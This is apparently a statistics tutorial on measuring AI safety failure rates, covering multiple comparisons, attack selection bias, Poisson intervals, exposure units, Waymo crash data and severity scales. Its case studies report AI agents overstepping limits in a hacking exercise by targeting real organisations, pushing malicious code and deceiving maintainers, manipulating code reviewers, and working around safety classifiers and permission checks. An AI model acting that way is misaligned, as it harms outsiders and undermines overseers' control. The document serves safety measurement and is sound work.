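Safety reports often divide results into categories such as weapons, fraud and self-harm. If two versions are equally safe and a developer compares them in 20 independent categories, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one "significant" difference. (Fisher's test gives fewer false alarms when successes are rare.)

The simplest correction, *Bonferroni's*, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 categories, each p-value must be below 0.0025. A drop from 8 successes to 1 or from 9 to 0 no longer counts as a difference, but a drop from 10 to 0 does. *Holm's* method has the same guarantee and is never less sensitive. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first that is too large. If the three smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.03, only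 the first counts as a difference.

*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) shows how to publish such results. For each comparison, its table gives the totals, the discordant counts, an interval for the difference, and p-values before and after Holm's correction for 40 tests. After one prompt change, Claude Fable 5.1 rejected 18 of 20 flawed problems, up from 15. It rejected four that it had not rejected before and failed to reject one that it had. The p-value is 0.38 before correction and 1 after, and the interval runs from −7 to 37 points, so a reader can see that 20 problems were too few to learn much.

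Correction protects against false claims of improvement, but it makes real deterioration easier to miss. Suppose attack successes in one of the 20 categories rise from 1 to 8 after an update. The p-value of 0.04 does not meet the corrected threshold, so the developer can truthfully report "no significant regressions". Greenland and colleagues note that people with a stake in finding no effect have a reason to select non-significant results. A developer should therefore correct the p-values behind claimed improvements, but treat an uncorrected p-value that suggests harm as a reason to retest that category with new prompts.

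### Reporting the best of many attacks

Attack researchers usually try many variants, and Beyer and colleagues observe that most papers report the settings that maximise the success rate for the available resources. The reported rate is too high if researchers choose and score the attack on the same prompts. In the earlier example with 20 templates, the true rate was 10%, but the measured rate of the best template averaged 18.5%.

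An ordinary confidence interval doesn't correct this. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval lies entirely above the true rate in about 2.5% of tests for one template chosen in advance, but in about 39% for the best of the 20.

This can also make a useless safeguard look effective. Suppose a developer picks the template that worked best against the old system, adds a safeguard that does nothing, and runs the same template again. The old system's rate averages 18.5% because the developer selected it for being high, while the new system's unselected rate averages 10%. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*, and it can affect any retest that uses only attacks that worked before. The developer can remove most of the false improvement by running the chosen template again on both systems and comparing only the new runs. Some of it remains if the developer also kept only the prompts that succeeded,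 since those may suit the old system's particular weaknesses.

The more complete remedy is to choose the attack on one set of prompts and measure it on another, against both systems. *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection* does this for a defence. It chooses the detection prompt by its validation results, then compares it with others on the 40 test subjects. Splitting 400 prompts in half makes the final interval about 1.4 times as wide, but valid for the chosen attack. If there are too few prompts to split, the tester can correct for the selection by giving each of the 20 attacks a 99.75% interval. The chance that any of the 20 intervals misses its true rate is then at most 5%, so the tester can safely report the interval for the best attack.

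Prompts are no longer fresh once someone uses their results to make another choice. Kaur proposes that independent bodies keep unpublished test sets under controlled access, and that developers register their harm categories, the smallest rates they aim to detect, their sampling plan and their decision rule before deciding whether to deploy. Readers can then use that record to count the planned comparisons and check whether the published one was among them.

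## Counting rare events against exposure

A test has a fixed list of trials, so the tester knows n. Once people are using a system, the developer may know only how many incidents occurred and roughly how much the system was used. Developers can measure this amount of use, called the *exposure*, in requests, sessions, users or hours, while carmakers measure it in miles. Dividing the count by the exposure gives a rate, such as three incidents per million sessions. When incidents are few, the rate can vary widely by chance, and the choice of exposure unit can change it by a factor of thousands.

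### The Poisson model and Garwood's interval

Suppose events happen independently of one another at a constant rate λ per unit of exposure. Over an exposure t, the expected count is μ = λt, and the actual count follows the Poisson distribution:

Pr(k events) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

The binomial model approaches the Poisson model when there are very many trials and each has a tiny chance of success. The Poisson formula doesn't include the number of trials, which is useful when that number is unknown.

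Garwood's exact interval, from 1936, uses the same reasoning as Clopper–Pearson, with Poisson probabilities in place of binomial ones. If χ²(q; d) is the value below which a share q of the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom lies, the lower and upper limits for the expected count are

L = χ²(0.025; 2k) / 2 and U = χ²(0.975; 2k + 2) / 2,

with L = 0 when there are no events.

| Events | 95% interval for the expected count | One-sided 95% upper bound | Relative error, 1/√k |
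|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.69 | 3.00 | – |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.57 | 4.74 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.62 to 8.77 | 7.75 | 58% |
| 10 | 4.80 to 18.39 | 16.96 | 32% |
| 100 | 81.4 to 121.6 | 118.1 | 10% |

The bound of 3.00 for no events is the rule of three again. A single event is compatible with an expected count from 0.03 to 5.6. Dividing the limits by the exposure gives an interval for the rate. Three incidents in 10 million sessions give a rate of 0.3 per million, with an interval of 0.06 to 0.88.

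The last column follows because a Poisson count has a standard deviation of √μ, so its relative error is about 1/√k and depends only on the number of events. Three incidents in a billion sessions give a much lower rate than three in 10 million, but in both cases the upper limit is 14 times the lower one. To estimate a rate to within 20% at 95% confidence, a developer needs about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 events.

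Published rates based on a few events are therefore unstable. A second incident doubles the published rate, and a fourth raises it by a third, while a 101st raises it by only 1%.

### Apparent trends at a constant rate

Here are two years of monthly incident counts for an imaginary system with a constant true rate of two incidents a month. The random numbers are the first 96 decimals of pi, taken in groups of four (0.1415, 0.9265 and so on) and converted to Poisson counts, so anyone can check the counts.

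| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 24 |
| Year 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 14 |

Incidents quadruple between October and December of the first year. If the alarmed developer added a safeguard at New Year that had no effect, a chart would still make it look effective. January has no incidents, the first quarter has three compared with eight in the previous quarter, and the second year's total is 42% lower than the first's.

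Monthly incident counts vary widely by chance, even when the underlying rate stays the same. At an average of two incidents a month, a year has an 82% chance of including at least one month with none and a 48% chance of including at least one with five or more. Two consecutive months differ by at least two incidents 44% of the time. If a safeguard halved the rate, the developer would need about two years of data before it and two years after it for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

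### Comparing counts with different exposures

Two periods or systems seldom have the same exposure. Suppose k₁ events occurred in exposure t₁ and k₂ in exposure t₂. If the two rates are equal, each of the k₁ + k₂ events had probability t₁/(t₁ + t₂) of occurring in the first period or system. Given the total, k₁ is binomial with that probability. The *conditional binomial test* compares k₁ with this distribution. It is the coin argument used earlier for two attack success rates, with the coin weighted by exposure.

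For example, a developer records six severe incidents in 2 million sessions, changes the system, and then records two in 3 million. The rates are 3 and 0.67 per million, a ratio of 4.5. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, each incident would have had a 40% chance of falling in the first period, and the two-sided p-value is 0.067. Converting the Clopper–Pearson limits for the first period's share of the incidents (six of eight) to odds, s/(1 − s), and multiplying by t₂/t₁ gives an interval of 0.8 to 46 for the ratio.

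```python
from scipy.stats import chi2, binomtest

k = 3
chi2.ppf(0.025, 2 * k) / 2        # 0.62
chi2.ppf(0.975, 2 * k + 2) / 2    # 8.77

# 6 events in 2 million sessions, then 2 in 3 million
test = binomtest(6, 8, 2 / 5)     # p = 0.067
share = test.proportion_ci(0.95, method="exact")
share.low / (1 - share.low) * 3 / 2      # 0.80
share.high / (1 - share.high) * 3 / 2    # about 46
```

For the two years of pi, the same test gives a p-value of 0.14.

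These methods assume that events are independent, but AI incidents often arrive in bursts. Someone posts a working jailbreak and others copy it, or a faulty update affects many sessions before anyone withdraws it. Counts then vary more than they would under a Poisson model, which statisticians call *overdispersion*. One check is to divide the variance of the monthly counts by their mean. The ratio should be near 1 for Poisson counts, and it is 1.04 for the 24 months above. If every burst contained four incidents, the ratio would be about 4, and the standard error would be twice the Poisson one.

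Suppose 12 incidents came from three bursts of four. Garwood's interval would be 6.2 to 21 if the 12 were independent, but treating each burst as one event and multiplying the resulting interval by four gives 2.5 to 35. For longer series, the usual choice is a *negative binomial* model, which lets the underlying rate vary. A handful of incidents is too few to estimate that extra variation. It is simpler to investigate each incident, group those with a common cause, and publish the number of incidents and the number of groups.

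### Choosing the exposure

Imagine that a coding agent deleted a customer's files without permission four times in a quarter. All of the following rates would be correct.

| Exposure | Amount in the quarter | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 200 million | 1 in 50 million |
| Sessions | 5 million | 1 in 1.25 million |
| Agent-hours | 1 million | 1 in 250,000 |
| Users | 400,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Tasks in which the agent could delete files and hadn't been told to | 20,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

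The first and last rates differ by a factor of 10,000. Most of the 200 million requests were irrelevant because the agent was answering a question or had no access to the files. Including them would make even a much worse agent's failures look negligible.

A large, irrelevant denominator can also reverse a trend. Suppose the company adds an autocomplete feature that can't delete anything, and total requests rise to 600 million. The agent deletes files eight times in the next quarter, again in 20,000 relevant tasks. Per request, the rate improves from 1 in 50 million to 1 in 75 million. Per relevant task, it doubles. (Eight against four could easily be chance, but it certainly isn't evidence of improvement.)

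The right measure of exposure depends on the question. Users are the natural unit for asking how many people a failure reached. Agent-hours suit agents that work for long stretches, where one request may lead to a minute's work or a day's. Judging how the system behaves when it has the chance to fail requires counting the occasions on which failure was possible. Those are the hardest to count, since someone has to define them and find them in the logs, preferably before looking at the incidents. A developer who can't count them all can estimate how common they are from a random sample of sessions.

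OpenAI's figures on mental health show that two valid denominators can give very different rates. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates per weekly user and per message. The last column uses the total of 800 million weekly users from TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week |
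|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The share of users is three to seven times the share of messages, because people in distress also write about other things. In the suicide row, the message share is lower even though it includes messages with implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, while the user share covers only users who show explicit signs of planning or intent.

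"0.01% of messages" and "560,000 people a week" describe the same problem but give very different impressions of it. The number of people is more useful for deciding how much care the problem deserves. The three rows can't safely be added together, because OpenAI notes that some people appear in more than one.

With counts this large, sampling error is trivial. The Poisson interval for an exact count of 560,000 people would extend only about 0.3% either side. Detection errors matter far more. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.05% of users, some 400,000 of the 560,000 would be false alarms. If it made no false alarms but missed half the real cases, the true figure would be 1.1 million. OpenAI says that it has to accept some false flags to catch enough real cases, and that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly.

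These figures measure how often people show signs of distress. They give the exposure for harmful replies to people in that state, not the rate of such replies. If ChatGPT responded badly to 2% of the messages with suicidal indicators, those failures would be one in 100,000 of all messages. That share would fall if people sent more messages about unrelated topics, such as recipes, even if ChatGPT's replies to people in distress did not improve.

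### Driving

Self-driving cars are the best-developed case of counting rare failures against exposure. The agreed unit of exposure is the mile, the failures are public, and human drivers provide a benchmark. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive 3.00 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

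The figure holds only if the cars perform perfectly. If they had the same death rate as human drivers, estimating that rate to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a fleet was 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of success, would require 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone.

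The robotaxi company Waymo has now driven almost exactly the first of those distances. It reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026, in five metropolitan areas, and compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts below are calculated from its published crash reductions, and the intervals use Garwood's method and treat the human benchmark as exact.

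| Crash outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 86% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The largest reduction is the least precisely estimated, because it rests on only three serious crashes. Waymo also described it as "20x fewer" in a September 2026 statement, but the interval for that ratio runs from about 7 to 94. The ratio would have been 14 with four crashes and 29 with two. Even at the low end of the interval, the improvement is large, and 271 million miles are enough to establish it.

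Waymo's headline figure for serious crashes has also risen, from 92% at 170 million miles to 94% at 221 million and then 95%. The number of serious crashes was three at both of the last two updates, and probably at the first as well if the benchmark was similar. So the whole increase comes from adding miles without another recorded serious crash. At the rate observed up to March, there was an even chance of no serious crash in the 51 million miles added by June. Those miles are good evidence that the cars remain far safer than human drivers, but very weak evidence that the cars have improved.

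Dividing the data by city makes the instability plain.

| City | Million miles | Waymo serious crashes | Expected of human drivers | Published change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 2 | 32.6 | −94% | −99% to −78% |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1 | 9.5 | −90% | −99.7% to −41% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 | 10.1 | −100% | −100% to −63% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 | 3.6 | −100% | −100% to +3% |
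| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 | 1.9 | −100% | −100% to +94% |

The reduction in serious crashes is 100% in three cities, but the strength of the evidence varies. It is strong in Los Angeles. In Atlanta, human drivers would have about a 15% chance of having no serious crash over the same distance, and the result is compatible with a crash rate nearly twice theirs. Reductions of 100% also tend to shrink as mileage grows. Waymo cites an insurance study that found no bodily injury claims over 3.8 million miles, and a later one that found a 92% reduction in such claims over 25 million miles.

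The table also shows that human drivers have almost four times as many serious crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. A fleet could lower its crash rate by moving cars from San Francisco to Phoenix, so Waymo weights the human benchmark by where its cars drive, down to small areas within each city. It can't yet adjust for the time of day, because the figures for human mileage are annual averages. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The comparison leaves out freeways.

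Even when the exposure is agreed, it is easy to count the wrong thing in the numerator. In 2022 US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes, involving 10.5 million vehicles. Over 3.2 trillion miles, that is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts its own cars that crash, so the fair benchmark is the rate of crashed vehicles. A fleet with 2.5 crashed cars per million miles would look a third worse than human drivers if compared with the crash rate, but a quarter better if compared with the crashed-vehicle rate.

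Like Waymo's analysis, an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a lower crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers. The rates were 1.28 and 4.06 crashes per million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate is equivalent to about 64 crashes in 50 million miles, with an interval of roughly 1.0 to 1.6 per million. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo had the higher rate in Austin. That result means little without the city's crash count and mileage, because a single city's rate may be based on only a few crashes.

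Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it still has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. Passing the 2016 test requires 275 million miles without a death. With one death, the required distance rises to 435 million miles, and with two, to 578 million.

The calculation also assumes that neither the cars nor the way people use them changes, as Lorenzo Strigini pointed out in a discussion quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because dividing them would leave too few events for each. The pooled rate is an average that includes versions no longer in use. AI developers who replace their models every few months also have to choose between pooling versions and separating them, usually with less exposure for each version.

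### Events that nobody recorded

A count of incidents includes only those that somebody noticed and reported. If each incident has a probability q of being recorded, independently of the others, the recorded count is still Poisson, but with mean qμ. Dividing Garwood's limits by q then gives an interval for μ, the expected number of actual incidents. With three recorded incidents and q = 50%, that interval is 1.2 to 17.5.

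Developers rarely know q. Since q can't exceed 100%, the lower limit of 0.62 still holds, but there is no upper limit. Three known incidents can therefore rule out a tiny rate but not a high one. Changes in q can also create trends. If a new monitoring tool raises detection from 20% to 60%, recorded incidents will triple on average even if the system behaves as before. Reporting rules can change too, as the US rule for self-driving crashes did in June 2025, and Waymo (2025) had to adapt its data.

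A comparison of crash rates is biased if one side reports a smaller share of its crashes. Robotaxi companies must report even minor contact, whereas human drivers fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo therefore raises the human benchmark for injury crashes, which gives an expected 1,024 crashes and a reduction of 841. Without the adjustment, the expected number would be about 696 and the reduction would be 513, or 74%. Some adjustment is clearly right, but the national estimate may not fit these cities, and Waymo's interval of 79% to 85% for the reduction doesn't include that uncertainty.

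Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries, which probably favours the human drivers. Its count could be incomplete, because it marks a case as "unknown" until it obtains the police report. It helps to calculate how many missed events would overturn the conclusion. Waymo would need 43 serious crashes, 40 more than it has counted, before the interval reached the human benchmark. A few late police reports could change the "20x fewer" figure considerably, but they couldn't plausibly eliminate the difference.

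A count misses harms that don't fit its definition of the event. The Verge Today (2026) describes a driverless Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Even with complete reporting, incidents like that seldom appear in the federal crash data because they involve no collision.

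## Separating failures by severity

Suppose a developer tests an AI agent in 10,000 sessions and finds 50 failures, all minor, such as a report in the wrong format. A new version fails 20 times in 10,000 sessions, but in two of those failures it deletes a customer's records. Few customers would want the new version, even though the overall failure rate fell from 0.5% to 0.2%, a drop that chance alone would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.0005).

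| Per 10,000 sessions | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Minor failures | 50 | 18 |
| Severe failures | 0 | 2 |
| 95% Poisson interval for the expected number of severe failures | 0 to 3.7 | 0.2 to 7.2 |

The evidence on severe failures is much weaker than the evidence on failures overall. If the two versions were equally prone to severe failures, both severe failures would occur in the new version's test one time in four. An old version that averaged two severe failures per 10,000 sessions would still show none in 14% of tests of that size. The developer can be confident that the new version fails less often overall, but can't yet tell whether its severe failures are more frequent.

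### Expected harm

If failures in class c occur at a rate λ_c per session, and each does harm s_c on average, then

expected harm per session = Σ λ_c × s_c.

Suppose a minor failure does one unit of harm and a severe one does 1,000. In 10,000 sessions, the old version's 50 minor failures did 50 units of harm. The new version's 18 minor and two severe failures did 18 + 2,000 = 2,018 units, about 40 times as much, and the two severe failures account for 99% of that total.

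The precision of the estimate depends on those two failures as well. For independent events, the estimated variance of the total harm is Σ k_c × s_c², where k_c is the number of failures in class c. The new version's standard error is therefore √(18 + 2 × 1,000²), or 1,414 units, which is 70% of the estimate. The relative error of the plain count of 20 failures is only 22%. One can also calculate how many equally harmful failures would give the same relative error as the harm estimate:

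(Σ k_c s_c)² / Σ k_c s_c² = 2.04.

So for estimating harm, the 20 failures are worth about two.

For the old version, the same formula gives 50 units with a standard error of 7. This estimate looks precise only because the sample contains no severe failures. The one-sided upper bound for a count of zero is 3.0 events, which would add 3,000 units to the 50.

The average harm within a class can also depend on events that nobody has observed. If 99 in 100 severe failures do 1,000 units of harm each, but the other one wipes out a whole company's data and does a million, the average for the class is about 11,000 units. A sample of two severe failures would include no such case 98% of the time. Putting those cases in a separate class doesn't supply the missing data, but the table then shows that none were observed.

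### Scales that define the classes in advance

If developers define severity levels only after seeing the failures, they can easily classify an awkward one as minor. Engineers and doctors usually write the definitions beforehand.

MIL-STD-882E, the US Defense Department's system safety standard, has four severity categories. The highest, "catastrophic", covers hazards that could cause a death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. The lowest, "negligible", covers injuries that cause no lost workdays and losses under $100,000. Assessors combine the category with one of six probability levels in a code, such as 1D for "catastrophic" and "remote". A matrix assigns a risk level to each combination.

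Suppose each session counts as one item and deleting a customer's records counts as catastrophic. Under the standard's example probability ranges, the old version's minor failures are low risk and the new version's severe failures are serious risk. The serious rating is well supported despite the tiny number of severe failures, because the whole interval for their rate (0.002% to 0.07%) lies within the "remote" range of one in a million to one in 1,000. The old version had no severe failures, but that isn't enough to put their probability at the next level down, "improbable", because ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million sessions without a severe failure.

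Cancer trials use a scale from the US National Cancer Institute with five grades, from mild (1) through severe (3) and life-threatening (4) to death (5), and written criteria for each kind of event. Researchers usually count each patient once, at the worst grade, and report the number at grade 3 or above beside the total. Regulators separately classify an event as "serious" if it led to death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a similar outcome. A severe headache may not qualify. On ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry, sponsors must list all serious events, however rare, with the numbers of people affected and at risk in each group. They may leave out other events below a frequency threshold of up to 5%.

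The military categories describe the harm a hazard could do, while the trial grades describe what happened to a patient. AI developers need to say which they are reporting, since a dangerous action that somebody happens to block would rank high for potential harm but low for actual harm.

Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks in early July 2026, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each step to be several times more serious than the last. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

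- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different offensive tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily attackers can find it

They add the scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise but not lower. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, they rate it CJS-0 regardless of its other scores.

This scale rates techniques, so a critical technique counts as one finding whether attackers use it once or 10,000 times. A developer still needs a count of successful uses. The level also depends on the date. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021 if no other tool could find the flaw, but it is CJS-0 today because every scanner detects it. The number of high-level jailbreaks could therefore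 fall because public tools have improved, even if the safeguards are no stronger.

Reporting only on the most severe class of failure leaves the number of less severe failures unknown. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that the company has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which is compatible with any number of jailbreaks at CJS-3. The card gives more detail about one outside test, in which Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours, sent over 6,500 requests, and reported 11 candidate breaks. On review, Anthropic found that one was work its policy allows, six produced no working exploit, and four led to an exploit only with help from a second, weaker model. These counts are far more informative than "11 breaks" or "no critical jailbreak" would be, though Anthropic sorted the cases itself after reading the transcripts.

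Each severity class also needs its own denominator. In a browser test described in the same card, attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 without safeguards in 10 of 110 scenarios, and Anthropic confirmed by hand that all 10 were low-severity. With no high-severity successes, the upper bound on the high-severity success rate would be 9.5% if 30 of the 110 scenarios were high-severity, and 26% if only 10 were.

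### Nine runs out of 43

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions, across ten runs, in which agents went beyond the exercise and targeted real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%, were affected.

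| Runs counted | Count | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models, any unsanctioned action | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, any unsanctioned action | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.07% to 14.9% |
| Mythos 5, any unsanctioned action | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 10.0% to 36.0% |
| Mythos 5, the most serious conduct | 1 of 43 | 2.3% | 0.06% to 12.3% |

The 21% rate counts all nine runs equally. Anthropic treats one transcript as primary and discusses the other eight together. In the primary one, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project and to deceive its maintainers. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that six of the other eight runs included repeated password guessing against the evaluation's own computer, and five included attempts to manipulate automated code reviewers. A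 reader who sees only the 21% might assume that all nine runs were as severe as the worst one, or that all were trivial.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm, partly because a human maintainer refused the code. The primary run would rank near the bottom on a scale of actual harm but much higher on a scale of potential harm. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

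The intervals in the table assume independent runs, but these runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions in public, where later agents found and reused them. AISI describes the 19 actions as a few connected behaviours, most of them from one agent's sustained activity. The true intervals are therefore probably wider, but the totals aren't enough to calculate by how much.

The 21% is also an average over unusual and varied conditions. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the safeguards that block dangerous hacking. Some prompts also mistakenly prohibited the intended solution. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of ten runs with faulty instructions. This count is separate from the nine, but it suggests that the overall figure could depend heavily on how many prompts contained the mistake. The mistake doesn't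 explain every case, because AISI also saw unsanctioned actions in some runs with sound instructions.

When the worst class contains a single event, investigators can learn more from studying that event closely than from its rate. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the primary run in simulation from just before the attack, with altered information. Even when its notes included an explicit instruction not to attack, the model attacked in 3 of 25 continuations. That 12% applies only to runs that have already reached that point, so it can't replace the 1 in 43 rate. The team also built 100 simulated scenarios to see how widely the behaviour occurs.

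### "Fewer than 0.01%" of completions

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes failures that the company found when monitoring its own staff's use of the model. In rare cases, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. In very rare cases, it started other agents with permission checks disabled. The card's executive summary puts these at "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions", where a completion is one response from the model.

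The 21% is more than 2,000 times as high, but the two figures come from different models, settings and kinds of conduct, and one counts responses while the other counts whole runs. The summary gives no count beside the percentage, and the possible counts vary enormously:

| Monitored completions | Largest count below 0.01% |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9 |
| 10 million | 999 |
| 1 billion | 99,999 |

Nine cases and 99,999 cases would call for very different responses from the company, even at the same rate.

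The choice of denominator matters as much. If each session has 200 completions and at most one failure, a failure rate of 0.01% per completion is 2% per session. If the failure can occur only when a permission check blocks the model, and that happens in only 1% of completions, the same failures make up 1% of those completions.

The summary also says that monitoring found no overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception. The strength of that evidence, too, depends on how many completions Anthropic monitored.

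Anthropic published both counts and search totals for four other incidents, in which its models gained access to real systems during hacking exercises. The incidents comprised seven runs, because one model attacked the same target in four runs. Anthropic's largest search covered about 481 million transcripts, which gives a rate of one run in 69 million. That total shows how thoroughly Anthropic looked, but it deliberately included huge numbers of transcripts from other kinds of work. An earlier scan gives a total closer to the number of opportunities for such an incident. It covered roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking exercises in which Anthropic believed the model could have reached the internet, and it found six of the seven runs, or one in 23,500.

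### Smaller counts and disagreeing raters

Dividing failures into classes makes the counts smaller and the intervals wider relative to the rates. In the opening example, the relative error is 22% for all 20 failures and 71% for the two severe ones. But the overall failure rate, though more precise, is a poor guide to how often the agent deletes records. Cumulative classes, such as "grade 3 or above" in cancer research, can reduce the loss of precision because each count also includes all the more severe failures.

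A hierarchical model can also use data from other versions or tasks. Suppose 2.5% of failures in earlier versions were severe, and the developer gives that history the weight of 40 failures, which is a Beta(1, 39) prior. (A full hierarchical model would estimate the weight from how much the versions differ.) After two severe failures in 20, the estimated severe share for the new version is 3/60, or 5%, with a 95% credible interval of 1.1% to 11.7%. The exact interval from the new version's data alone is 1.2% to 31.7%. For the old version, with no severe failures in 50, the estimate is 1/90, or 1.1%, instead of zero. At 1,000 units per severe failure, the new version's estimated harm is then about 1.7 times the old version's, compared with 40 times when calculated from the raw counts.

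Comparing a new version with earlier ones is more believable if they fail in much the same ways. If an update has introduced a new kind of failure, pooling pulls the estimate towards earlier results that no longer apply. Developers should therefore publish the raw counts beside any pooled estimate.

Raters also disagree about severity, and percentage agreement can hide it. Suppose two people each label two of the 20 failures severe, but they have only one in common. They agree on 18 of 20, or 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which is 0.1² + 0.9² = 82% here:

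κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement. In this example, the two people agreed on only one of the three failures that either called severe. The developer can report the severe count as one to three and show the disputed cases. The disagreement affects the estimate less than chance does, since even an undisputed count of two is compatible with an expected count from 0.2 to 7.2.

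Definitions based on observable facts, such as whether an action affected outsiders or whether anyone could reverse it, leave less room for disagreement than words like "serious". Motives are harder to classify. Anthropic first described three of its four incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had said in their reasoning that the targets were simulated. After further tests, it concluded that the reasoning was biased and that the incidents showed misalignment. A severity table should therefore include a date and record any reclassification.

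### Weighted scores

A single weighted score would be simpler to publish and compare. The difficulty is choosing the weights, because they can decide the result. Here are the totals for the opening example:

| One severe failure counts as | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minor failures | 50 | 38 |
| 16 minor failures | 50 | 50 |
| 100 minor failures | 50 | 218 |
| 1,000 minor failures | 50 | 2,018 |

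A developer could report a 24% improvement or a fortyfold deterioration from the same counts, depending on how it weights severity. Published scales seldom specify exact weights. Anthropic's jailbreak levels are each "several times" more serious than the last. A critical jailbreak is 27 times as serious as a low-severity one if "several" means three, and 1,000 times as serious if it means ten.

Adding up scores also lets a low value on one axis offset a high value on another. Anthropic's draft accounts for this by letting assessors raise the level when one output is dangerous enough by itself, even if the technique that produced it is narrow or unreliable.

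Still, anyone choosing between the two versions has to decide, at least implicitly, how many minor failures count as much as one severe failure. A developer who wants a score can fix the weights before testing and publish the separate counts alongside the score. Readers who disagree with the weights can then apply their own, or calculate the weight at which the two versions score the same. That weight is 16 for the observed counts. Across the confidence interval for the new version's severe failures, it ranges from about 4 to 132, even if the old version never fails severely.

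## Estimating failure rates too low to observe in testing

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 independent tests, sees no failures, and releases the system, which then receives ten million similar requests. The zero-count bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, so the test results are compatible with anywhere from zero to about 30,000 failures among those requests. To lower the bound to one failure in ten million requests, the developer would need about 30 million tests without a failure.

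Estimating failure rates too low to observe takes more information than whether each test passed. A language model generates a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each at random according to probabilities it has calculated. A query that the model refused once might get a harmful answer one time in 100 or one time in a trillion, and a single pass-or-fail result can't show which.

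Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to five open-weight models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled tokens at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Part of the increase may come from the automated judge's false positives, which accumulate over 10,000 answers.

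The methods below use different kinds of extra information, and each makes an assumption about the *tail*, the rare and extreme end of a distribution, where the test has few or no observations.

| Method | Extra information | Assumption about the tail |
|---|---|---|
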